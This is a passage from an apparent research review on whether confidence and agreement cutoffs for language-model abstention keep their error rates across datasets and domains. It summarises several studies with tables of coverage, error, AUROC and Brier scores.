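Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare because a letter either matches or doesn't. For open answers, a rule that requires identical text would cut the agreement rate in the Suez Canal example from 0.7 to 0.4 if three of the seven matching replies read "November 1869". Such a rule therefore lowers agreement rates in domains with long or variable answers but not in multiple-choice domains.

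Cole and colleagues counted answers as agreeing only if their text was identical after removing capitals and punctuation. They briefly tried a trained model that judges whether two answers are equivalent, but it didn't meaningfully improve calibration. Their answers were mostly short names and dates, so this result is weak evidence about domains with longer answers. Even multiple-choice responses can need filtering. Before Althoubi removed responses that named no offered option, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test.

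Changing which answers count as correct changes the reliability curve but not the agreement rate. On ambiguous questions about times and dates, Cole and colleagues found that a model could answer 13.5% of questions at 80% accuracy if an answer to any reasonable reading of the question counted, but 2.4% if the answer had to fit the reading the model had chosen.

### Wrong answers that repeat

Agreement can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled fifteen answers per question at temperature 0.5 and identified the errors where every sample matched the model's temperature-zero answer. Answers matched if each implied the other. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of fully repeated errors held steady or rose slightly.

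Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. On repeated errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, around chance or worse. This is almost guaranteed, because repeated errors are defined as those on which the samples agree perfectly. Repeated errors therefore limit how far an operator can lower the error rate among answered questions by raising the cutoff, as with the 5% among unanimous answers in the first invented example. In a new domain where the samples are unanimous on 40% of the questions and unanimously wrong on 6%, no cutoff on agreement can bring that error rate below 15%.

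Unanimity can also become so common that agreement no longer helps tell right answers from wrong ones. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) examined models that call software tools, with five samples for each call. The more often the samples were unanimous, the worse agreement separated right calls from wrong ones (correlation −0.96).

### Accuracy at high agreement, by dataset

Cole and colleagues' results for PaLM show how much a usable cutoff can vary between question sets. All figures below use ten samples.

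| Questions | Share answered correctly | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.5% | 0.84 | 88.1% |
| Google searches, clearly worded | 51.7% | 0.83 | 45.4% |
| Google searches, ambiguous | 44.8% | 0.82 | 26.2% |
| Questions that depend on place | 35.6% | 0.80 | 13.7% |
| Questions that depend on time | 35.7% | 0.80 | 13.5% |

The signal ranks answers almost equally well in every row, but coverage at 80% accuracy falls from 88% on TriviaQA to as low as 14% on the other datasets, where the operator must decline most questions. The study chose the best operating point separately for each dataset and did not test a cutoff from one on another, but a cutoff loose enough to answer 88% of the trivia questions would probably let through too many errors on the others.

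In July 2026, Ding published a larger audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, of 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each student wrote their own prompts and drew fifty samples per question at temperature 1.0, on GPQA Diamond and AIME. Three groups of students ran the mini model without step-by-step reasoning, so the table gives ranges for that setup.

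| Model | Mean agreement, GPQA / AIME | Most common answer right, GPQA / AIME | GPQA results with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 / 0.39 | 40% / 23% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80–0.83 / 0.46–0.58 | 51–52% / 24–36% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 / 0.61 | 58% / 44% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 / 0.46 | 48% / 17% | 77% | 48% |

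A cutoff of 0.8 would have helped the full GPT-4.1 model little on GPQA, declining 23% of the results and raising accuracy from 48% to 52%. Asking the mini model to reason step by step changed its reliability curve without visibly affecting coverage. The share of results above 0.8 stayed at 59%, but the error among them fell from 39% to 28%.

Agreement was much lower on AIME than on GPQA for every model, which fits AIME's larger answer space, though its problems were also harder for the models. Mean agreement exceeded accuracy on both tests, by 21 to 41 percentage points on GPQA and by 16 to 29 on AIME. Agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME for every model. Ding reports the error for agreement above 0.8 only on GPQA, so the audit does not show how that cutoff would have performed on AIME.

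Part of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options. Ding reordered the options of 48 questions at random and sampled again. The mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer kept the same content across the orderings for only 35% of the questions. The full model's accuracy fell from 46% to 39%, and its most common answer kept the same content for 56% of the questions. The sample is small and the uncertainty ranges for accuracy overlap. Still, an operator can remove this source of agreement by shuffling the options for every sample and comparing the content of the chosen options.

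The audit is also limited because the students did not record which model versions they used, and some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys, which would inflate the count of confident errors. The GPT-4.1 models lack the built-in reasoning of newer systems. Ding ran a smaller check on 48 GPQA questions with three Claude models, drawing ten samples each. Among answers with an agreement of 0.8 or more, Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 43%, Sonnet 4.6 on 20% and Opus 4.7 on 36%. Haiku's error rate was about twice Sonnet's at the same cutoff, so an operator who changes models has to check the cutoff again even if the questions stay the same.

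### Cutoffs carried to another dataset

Few studies set a cutoff on agreement rates in one dataset and report the error in another. Most of the closest work uses scores other than agreement rates. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* set cutoffs on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, and applied them to another benchmark, FactScore. The error stayed broadly in line with the targets, but the trade-off between error and coverage was worse than on LongFact. Both benchmarks ask for the same kind of writing, so the test doesn't cover a change of answer format, which is the change that affects agreement rates most.

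Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, trained a small model to score answers to questions about images and used it unchanged on five other benchmarks, where it gave higher coverage at low error rates than most alternatives. They argue that checking consistency across repeated answers takes too much computation and gives only coarse scores, with little coverage when the error limit is strict. Because their score is trained and also uses the image, their results don't show how well an agreement cutoff would work in a new domain.

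*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested cutoffs without changing the domain. It repeatedly split each test set in half, set a cutoff on one half to decline a chosen share of questions, and measured the share declined on the other half. The chosen and measured shares differed by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. Sampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain larger differences after a change of dataset, at least for test sets of similar size.

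### Agreement between different models

An operator could ask several models once each and measure how many agree. This measure might transfer better between domains if different models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama3.1-70B repeated the error on only 9.6%. A second model would usually break the agreement on such questions.

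Ding found much more overlap on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong. For GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 it was 10 of 14, and for GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12. Chance would give between 27% and 38%, and the excess for Opus could be luck. The two studies count differently, since Tan and colleagues include questions that the second model got right. Answer format probably also explains some of the gap, because a four-option question has only three wrong answers, while a free-text question has many more.

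The binomial table also applies to ten models that guess independently, so the number of possible answers still affects the agreement rate when ten models replace ten samples. A cutoff on the share of models that agree would still be too loose on yes/no questions if the operator had tuned it on open-ended ones.

Some evidence suggests that adding a second model makes a score more stable across domains. Tan and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to detect repeated errors on SciQ and TriviaQA. Testing a probe on the other dataset lowered its AUROC by an average of 0.059 compared with a probe trained on that dataset. When they added the internal states of a second model, the average drop was 0.036, and the drop was smaller in six of eight cases. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) likewise found that a score drawing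 on a second model gave higher accuracy at equal coverage than a single-model score, on general-knowledge questions and arithmetic word problems. Neither result involves counting matching answers, and both concern how well a score ranks answers. They make it plausible that agreement between models holds up better in a new domain than a single-model score does, but they don't show that an operator could keep the same cutoff there.

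## How stated confidence changes, or fails to change, across domains

The number of answers a question allows partly determines agreement rates, but it doesn't directly affect stated confidence. A model can state 0.9 confidence in a blind guess or in a date it has seen many times. A cutoff on stated confidence therefore means the same thing in a new domain only if the model states lower confidence where it is wrong more often.

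### A few values, most of them high

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about short videos. For each question, the model received 15 to 18 still frames, picked one of five options and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. Ortiz then applied a range of cutoffs to the stated confidence.

| Cutoff | Questions answered | Coverage | Error among answered questions |
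|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 292 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.63 | 263 | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 189 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The error falls each time the cutoff rises, so the signal is useful here, but coverage falls unevenly. Raising the cutoff from 0.71 to 0.83 removes two questions, while raising it from 0.83 to 0.92 removes 137. The model mostly gave round numbers such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so raising the cutoff has little effect until it passes one of these values, when it removes every question with that score.

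Ortiz solved for the cutoff that would keep the error within 10% and got 0.706. Rounding this to 0.7 would mean accepting about 72 more answers, 40% of them wrong, and the error would nearly double to 17.9%. A cutoff of 0.8 would be much safer because the model almost never stated a confidence between 0.71 and 0.83, so small changes in how it rounds would make little difference.

Averaging several ratings doesn't stop scores from bunching together. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had models list the pieces of information an answer would need and rate their support for each from 0 to 1. The system answered if the average reached the cutoff. On 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, eleven models answered an average of 94.5% of the questions at a cutoff of 0.5, 93.7% at 0.8, and 87.6% at 0.9. Şenol attributes the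 small change between 0.5 and 0.8 to concentrated scores.

Training can bunch stated confidence values even more tightly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to teach OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose stated confidence was almost always near the top, to state probabilities that matched how often it was right. After two of the three training runs, the model stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers, so it would answer nearly every question at any cutoff up to 29% and almost none at a higher one. Such training does not always have this effect. The same training on Qwen2.5-7B produced 14 different values and a usable signal, and Lin, Hilton and Evans had earlier taught GPT-3 to state graded confidence.

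Bunching also means that a small drop in scores in a new domain can cause many more abstentions. If the model switches from 0.9 to 0.8 on many questions, a cutoff of 0.9 makes it abstain on all of them, even if it is right almost as often as before.

### Two thirds fewer video frames

Ortiz also asked the model the same 300 questions with only six frames per video. The median stated confidence was 0.9 with both 18 frames and six. Ortiz concludes from this and related results that control over errors "does not transfer across distribution shift" and that the model doesn't detect when it lacks the evidence to answer.

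The error figures don't support such a broad conclusion. At the cutoff of 0.71, the error rate among answered questions was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with six, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The counts below, calculated from Ortiz's coverage and error rates, break down the drop in coverage.

| Stated confidence | 18 frames: answers | Wrong | 6 frames: answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
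| 0.71 or more | 191 | 18 (9%) | 161 | 15 (9%) |
| 0.63 to 0.71 | 72 | 29 (40%) | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Below 0.63 | 33 | 23 (70%) | 56 | 37 (66%) |

The reliability curve barely moved when the model was given fewer frames. The model gave fewer answers a high score and more a low one, which is what an operator would want from a confidence signal. An operator with a 10% error budget could have kept the same cutoff, and the model would have answered fewer questions. Ortiz acknowledges that the error at a fixed cutoff stays similar, and uses "overconfidence" to mean that confidence stays high when the model can see less.

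When the number of frames was cut by 67%, the model's mean stated confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy, which is close to what a well-calibrated score would do. Without any cutoff, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.6% (3.8 percentage points) and mean confidence fell from 0.818 to 0.786 (3.2 points). Ortiz argues that confidence, which fell by only 3.3%, should have fallen roughly in step with the evidence. But the number of frames is a poor measure of how answerable a question is, because many of these questions can be answered from a few pictures, as Ortiz also notes.

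The unchanged median is also weak evidence because the scores are bunched near the top. The share of answers scored 0.9 or higher fell from 64% to 55%, but the median can't drop below 0.9 until that share falls below half.

Ortiz ran the test in both directions, applying the cutoff tuned on 18 frames to six frames and the cutoff tuned on six frames to 18. The cutoffs were 0.706 and 0.705, so they select the same answers and the two tests amount to a single comparison. The sample is also small enough that the comparison could miss a real difference of a few points. With 18 errors in 191 answers, the true error rate could be between about 6% and 14%, and the range for six frames is similar.

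The results by type of question are less reassuring. The set has 100 questions about causes, 100 about the order of events and 100 that ask for descriptions. The same cutoff of 0.71 gave:

| Question type | Coverage, 18 frames | Coverage, 6 frames | Error, 18 frames | Error, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 57% | 40% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Order of events | 53% | 40% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Descriptions | 81% | 81% | 7.4% | 13.6% |

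On descriptive questions, the model's coverage didn't change, but its wrong answers rose from six to eleven. On the other two types, it declined more often and its error rate fell, so the changes cancelled out in the average. They might not have with a different mix of questions. Even with all the frames, a cutoff that kept the error rate within 10% on the whole set gave a 17% error rate on questions about the order of events (nine wrong answers out of 53). These counts are small, but they suggest that a change of question type can affect a cutoff's performance more than a loss of evidence can.

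Ortiz repeated the test with token probabilities to see whether the problem came from asking the model for a number. In a separate run, the model replied with a single letter, and the score was the probability of that letter among the five. When the frames were cut, the mean score rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876, and the share of answers scoring 0.9 or higher rose from 61% to 63%, whereas stated confidence had fallen. But accuracy under this prompt dropped by only 1.1 points, so even a well-calibrated score would have fallen only slightly.

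In a harder test, the model received six frames from only the first or only the second half of each video. Accuracy under the single-letter prompt fell from 82.4% to 77.3% and 78.7%, but the mean token probability stayed at 0.861 and 0.872, so it did not reflect most of the drop. Stated confidence worked better in the same conditions. At the 0.71 cutoff, the error was 8.9% with the first half and 10.3% with the second, and coverage was about 52% in both.

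These results come from 300 questions and one model that is now several generations old. The questions also stayed the same and only came with less information, which is a milder change than moving to new questions.

### Different best cutoffs for exams and documents

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared cutoffs on a set of 553 science and engineering exam questions with pictures and a set of 1,526 questions about long documents. They made about 45% of the questions in each set unanswerable, for example by masking most of a picture, hiding a page or asking about a year that the document doesn't cover.

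The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate its confidence from 1, "Least Confident", to 5, "Extremely Confident". The cutoff in the table is the lowest rating at which the system answers, so only four cutoffs on this scale can make it decline anything. The error columns are calculated from the published rates, and they are so high because they count any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong. The researchers judged cutoffs by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect decisions.

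| Cutoff | Exams: coverage | Exams: error | Exams: MCC | Documents: coverage | Documents: error | Documents: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.5% | 66% | 0.113 | 87.1% | 58% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 92.0% | 65% | 0.096 | 79.0% | 54% | 0.315 |
| 4 | 83.7% | 63% | 0.091 | 73.1% | 51% | 0.342 |
| 5 | 54.8% | 53% | 0.068 | 54.8% | 40% | 0.368 |

By MCC, the loosest cutoff is best for the exams and the strictest is best for the documents. An operator who tuned the cutoff on the exams and kept it for the documents would get an MCC of 0.231 there instead of 0.368. Madhusudhan and colleagues chose each best cutoff on the same questions they used to score it, so even the higher figures overstate the method's performance.

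This reversal is partly due to the measure. Their MCC counts declining an answerable question as a mistake even when the model would have got it wrong. About 160 exam answers had a rating of exactly 4, and only about 30 of them were right. Most operators would want to decline these questions, but doing so lowers the MCC. The strictest cutoff gives the lowest error rate among answered questions on both sets.

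The same rating means different things on the two sets, regardless of the measure. At a cutoff of 5, coverage is 54.8% on both, but the error is 53% on the exams and 40% on the documents. Answers rated 4 were right 19% of the time on the exams and 17% on the documents. The gap is at the top of the scale, where the rating stands for "extremely confident".

The same researchers also tested agreement by drawing ten samples per question and having the system decline unless more than half matched. Under this rule, it declined 17% of the unanswerable exam questions and 69% of the unanswerable document questions. On these questions, neither stated confidence nor agreement behaved the same way in both domains.

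### Factual questions in two formats

Şenol applied the same 0.9 cutoff to 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Across the five of eleven models tested on both datasets, average coverage fell from 88.6% on TruthfulQA to 83.0% on Natural Questions, while average error among answered questions rose from 10.5% to 33.0%.

The error rate tripled while coverage fell by less than six points. Some of the gap comes from the format, since TruthfulQA is multiple choice and the search queries need free-form answers, which are matched by meaning. Most of it comes from the search queries being harder. The same five models got 41% of them wrong when they reasoned step by step and could not abstain. The cutoff still helped on both sets, so a designer could keep it to reduce wrong answers, but not to guarantee a particular error rate. Şenol states that whether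 cutoffs transfer between datasets and domains is unresolved, which is a fair reading of these results.

The cutoff also did more harm than good on TruthfulQA, if a refusal is as bad as an error. It withheld answers to about 100 questions per model, and with step-by-step reasoning the models had answered 69% of those questions correctly.

Stated confidence is not always stuck near the top of the scale, at least for some models and some prompts. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked for a confidence score in a prompt that also announced points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions and set out principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. They then made the model guess on every question it had declined. On PopQA's factual questions, GPT-5 mini's forced guesses were mostly wrong and had low stated confidence, with many between 0.1 and 0.4 and a peak near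 0.3. The right answers it had volunteered had stated confidence between 0.8 and 1.0.

The prompt also helped on other questions. Zong and colleagues tested five models on PopQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA-Verified. In fourteen of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, the full prompt was better than its stripped-down versions at steering abstentions towards questions the model would have got wrong. It also lowered the error on both the most and the least popular thirds of PopQA. However, these results compare prompts within each dataset, and a prompt that does best on every dataset could still leave very different error rates from one to another.

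Calibration varied between models. With a plain request for confidence on the same PopQA questions, the expected calibration error was 0.17 for GPT-5 mini, 0.39 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 0.53 for Llama-3-8B. The full prompt lowered these to 0.10, 0.33 and 0.45.

### Cutoffs written into the prompt

An operator could avoid tuning by telling the model the cutoff. Since Chow's rule sets the threshold only from the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions, one instruction, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% sure", should work in every domain. This requires the model to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right and to compare that probability with the number in the prompt.

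Moon tested this on twelve versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave a threshold t and a scoring rule equivalent to the one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer earned none and abstaining earned t points. Some prompts also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions the models abstained on.

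| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line that named the abstention reply changed abstention by about 70 points. The threshold had almost no effect, and without that line, a stricter threshold made the models abstain slightly less. A system with fixed beliefs about its own answers should abstain more when the threshold is stricter.

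Moon also found little effect from raising t in four models that had more room to decline questions than those already declining 93%. With the extra line, these four abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, and raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Moon tested whether the models lacked a usable estimate of their own accuracy to compare with the threshold. The prompt showed a model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, such as 70%, so a model following the rule would give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means the threshold has no effect, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31, but on real questions, raising the threshold changed their abstention rates by only about three points.

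Bigger models respond more to a stated threshold, though not accurately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o and three large open models to answer four-option questions, rate their confidence, and abstain if it fell below a stated threshold. They conclude that the models do use their confidence to follow these instructions. But Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, when it should never have abstained, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

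The points announced by Zong and colleagues also set a threshold. With one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score if the chance of being right is above 70%. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 100 points, the threshold rises above 99%, and a model that followed the points would answer almost no questions. GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it answered was 41.8% with the small penalty and 42.5% with the large one. Raising the reward for abstaining had far more effect, but still too little. At 40 points for abstaining, a model should never answer, yet GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

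Training a model to follow a stated threshold helps up to a point, as He and colleagues found with their four-billion-parameter model. Moon trained OLMo 3 on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, both versions answered about 93% of questions at 0.75. A developer who edits a prompt to suit a new domain could undo the effect of the training without noticing.

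Moon's alternative was to keep the threshold outside the model and apply it to P(True), after using labelled questions to convert P(True) to a probability of being right. Stricter thresholds then always mean fewer answers. With labels from the test questions themselves, the system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With labels from TriviaQA, it answered 29% of PopQA questions at 0.75, and so many of those answers were wrong that it would have scored better by declining every question. From PopQA to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but did not make the system score worse than declining everything. An operator who sees only text would have to convert stated confidence instead, which takes only a few bunched values and so provides less information for fitting a curve.

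## Cross-task results from the first self-evaluation studies

Moon's finding that labels from TriviaQA give the wrong conversion for PopQA has precedents in two studies from 2022. In both, researchers fitted or prompted a model to estimate its own accuracy, then examined the estimates on several kinds of task. The models were far weaker than current ones, but newer models have made the same errors.

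### One cutoff of 0.5 on five tasks

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not trained further as chat assistants. The models answered questions from five tasks with free-form answers: TriviaQA; LAMBADA, where the model fills in a missing word at the end of a passage; arithmetic; GSM8K, which contains school mathematics word problems; and HumanEval, which contains programming problems. The model sampled an answer at temperature 1 and then judged whether it was true, which gave its P(True).

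The researchers kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 and compared their accuracy with the accuracy of all answers. On each task, the largest model's accepted answers were right more often than its answers overall, and the gain grew with model size. The researchers charted these accuracies but didn't tabulate them, so the direction of the gain is clearer than its size. The comparison leaves out coverage, so it doesn't show how many right answers the cutoff discarded.

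Under Chow's rule, 0.5 is the right cutoff in any domain if the score is calibrated and a wrong answer is twice as bad as a refusal. The researchers kept the cutoff at 0.5 across tasks, but they calibrated the score separately for each task by putting 20 judged examples in the prompt, drawn at random from the task they were testing. An operator who wanted the same result in a new domain would need 20 labelled examples from that domain.

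The researchers also tried one fixed prompt for every task, with six examples they had written themselves in the style of trivia, arithmetic and fill-in-the-blank questions. P(True) was then poorly calibrated, and typical answers scored close to 0.5. On arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have accepted nearly all the wrong ones. The scores still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding examples from the task improved calibration much more than AUROC, which suggests that the examples mostly moved scores to the correct side of the cutoff and did little to reorder them.

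On GSM8K and HumanEval, however, the fixed prompt gave higher accuracy above the cutoff than the 20 examples did, possibly because the answers are long.

In the best-performing setup, the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them, which let it take agreement into account. This helped on trivia, LAMBADA and arithmetic, where answers are short, and less on word problems and code.

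A separate test shows why agreement might mislead on code. The researchers drew 200 answers per question and used token probabilities to measure how varied they were. Low variety was associated with correct answers on TriviaQA. On HumanEval, it became a worse predictor of correctness as the models grew, because larger models often solved a problem with many different correct programs. Agreement rates would have the same weakness if an operator compared programs by their text, and a cutoff tuned on trivia would then lead the model to withhold correct code.

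### One correction for three evaluations

The most encouraging result for reusing a setting across tasks comes from a quick side experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards replies that people prefer, gave badly calibrated probabilities. Applying the same temperature of 2.5 to those probabilities largely repaired calibration on three evaluations.

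The correction divides each option's log-probability by 2.5 and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. With two options, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and 0.9 becomes 0.71. An answer needs an original probability of 0.996 to reach 0.9 after the correction. A probability of 0.5 stays the same, so the correction doesn't change which answers clear a cutoff of 0.5, but it can change which ones clear any other cutoff.

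This is evidence that a single correction can work across tasks when the scores are too extreme by a similar factor on all of them. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. The method also needs token probabilities, and agreement rates and stated confidence may not be off by a constant factor.

Newer measurements suggest that the size of the correction to stated confidence can differ a lot between domains. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked three open models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, before they answered it, and compared the reply with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, the Brier score of Olmo-3-7B was 0.288 on TriviaQA, worse than the 0.275 expected from scores drawn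 at random, and 0.048 on GSM8K. A rising curve fitted to labelled questions from the same dataset lowered the TriviaQA score to 0.168 and the GSM8K score only to 0.038. The study didn't apply the curve from one dataset to another.

### Predicting success from the question alone

In the second part of their study, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data, so the model learned to predict a probability of about two thirds. They trained the whole model along with the added output.

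Kadavath et al. (2022) also considered a method much closer to stated confidence, in which the model would answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped it would do better on new tasks when the prompt contained examples, but dropped it after early experiments showed no major gain.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports how the trained output did on four other tasks: LAMBADA, arithmetic, GSM8K and a set of Python functions collected from GitHub. It also reports results for a second version trained on all the tasks except GSM8K. The table gives the results for the largest model, counting a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right.

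| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Kadavath and colleagues never applied a cutoff chosen on one task to another task, so the conclusions below about cutoffs are inferred from these scores.

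On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked questions better than it did on trivia (0.928 against 0.864), but its Brier score was worse (0.194 against 0.151). Broader training lowered the Brier score on the same arithmetic questions to 0.042. The simplest explanation is that the trivia-trained scores had nearly the right order but the wrong values. The calibration curves support this, since scores on new tasks were mostly too low. An operator who kept a cutoff from trivia would have declined many arithmetic questions that the model could answer, and could have recovered most of them by lowering the cutoff.

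LAMBADA is a worse case. The scores there were uniformly low, and the Brier score of 0.431 is far above the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would get. If every score had been 0.1, a Brier score of 0.431 would mean that the model could answer 53% of the questions. Even if every score had been 0, it could have answered 43%. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model would therefore have declined almost every question, including hundreds in every thousand that it could answer. Lowering the cutoff would have restored coverage but done little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because the AUROC was only 0.606.

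On GSM8K, which neither version saw in training, the version trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the version trained on four tasks was better calibrated but overconfident. With the same cutoff, the first would tend to decline too many questions and the second would tend to answer too many that it got wrong. Broader training improved every GSM8K metric but still didn't make it safe to apply a fixed cutoff to the scores. The GSM8K Brier scores also look better than they should, because the model got most of the problems wrong, so low confidence scores were usually correct.

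P(IK) did respond sensibly to some changes an operator might make within a task. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On GSM8K, hints towards the solution raised it, and misleading hints raised it less. Adding document search to a system would therefore change the score distribution for a good reason, since the model can answer more questions.

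P(IK) may depend more on how hard a question is for any model than on what a particular model knows. The researchers trained P(IK) for two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, then compared scores on trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. One model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. The other model's averages were 0.477 and 0.409. These gaps of six or seven points show that P(IK) reflects some knowledge specific to the model, but they are too small to correct a cutoff when the model's strengths differ from the usual ones.

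### Newer versions of P(IK)

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a P(IK) classifier on Qwen-14B using ARC, a set of school science questions. On SciQ, another science dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.921 for a classifier trained on SciQ. On reading comprehension and common-sense questions, its AUROC was 6 to 10 points lower than that of classifiers trained on those tasks. On GSM8K, a classifier trained on that dataset had an AUROC of 0.693, but the ARC classifier's was 0.477, slightly worse than chance, so no cutoff on its score could have helped.

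Lang and colleagues also tested something close to a cutoff moved between tasks. They trained a large model on labels from a small, less accurate one, replacing a label with the large model's own answer whenever its P(IK) was above 0.8. They trained the P(IK) classifier on ARC and used the same 0.8 cutoff on three other datasets. On all three, the large model's final accuracy was 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than without the classifier, but final accuracy doesn't show what share of the answers above 0.8 were wrong.

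Yang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from the question alone how often the model would answer it correctly. They trained probes separately on each of seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven. The table shows Brier scores for Qwen3-8B. The last column is for the agreement rate over 20 samples, which needs no training.

| Test questions | Share answered correctly | Probe trained on the same dataset | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on SimpleQA | Trained on MATH | Agreement rate |
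|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| SimpleQA | 3% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| GSM8K | 94% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| MATH | 83% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| AIME | 21% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| MMLU | 79% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| GPQA | 50% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The model solves most MATH problems but gets almost none of SimpleQA's short factual questions right. The probe trained on MATH had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA. For the score to be that high, the probe must have predicted a chance above 0.5 of a correct answer on at least three quarters of the SimpleQA questions. A system with a cutoff of 0.5 would have answered those questions and got at least 95% of them wrong.

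The probe trained on SimpleQA failed in the opposite direction. Its Brier score was 0.44 on GSM8K, where the model is right 94% of the time. For another model, gpt-oss-20b, it was 0.85, so most of the probe's confidence scores must have been very low, as they were on LAMBADA in 2022.

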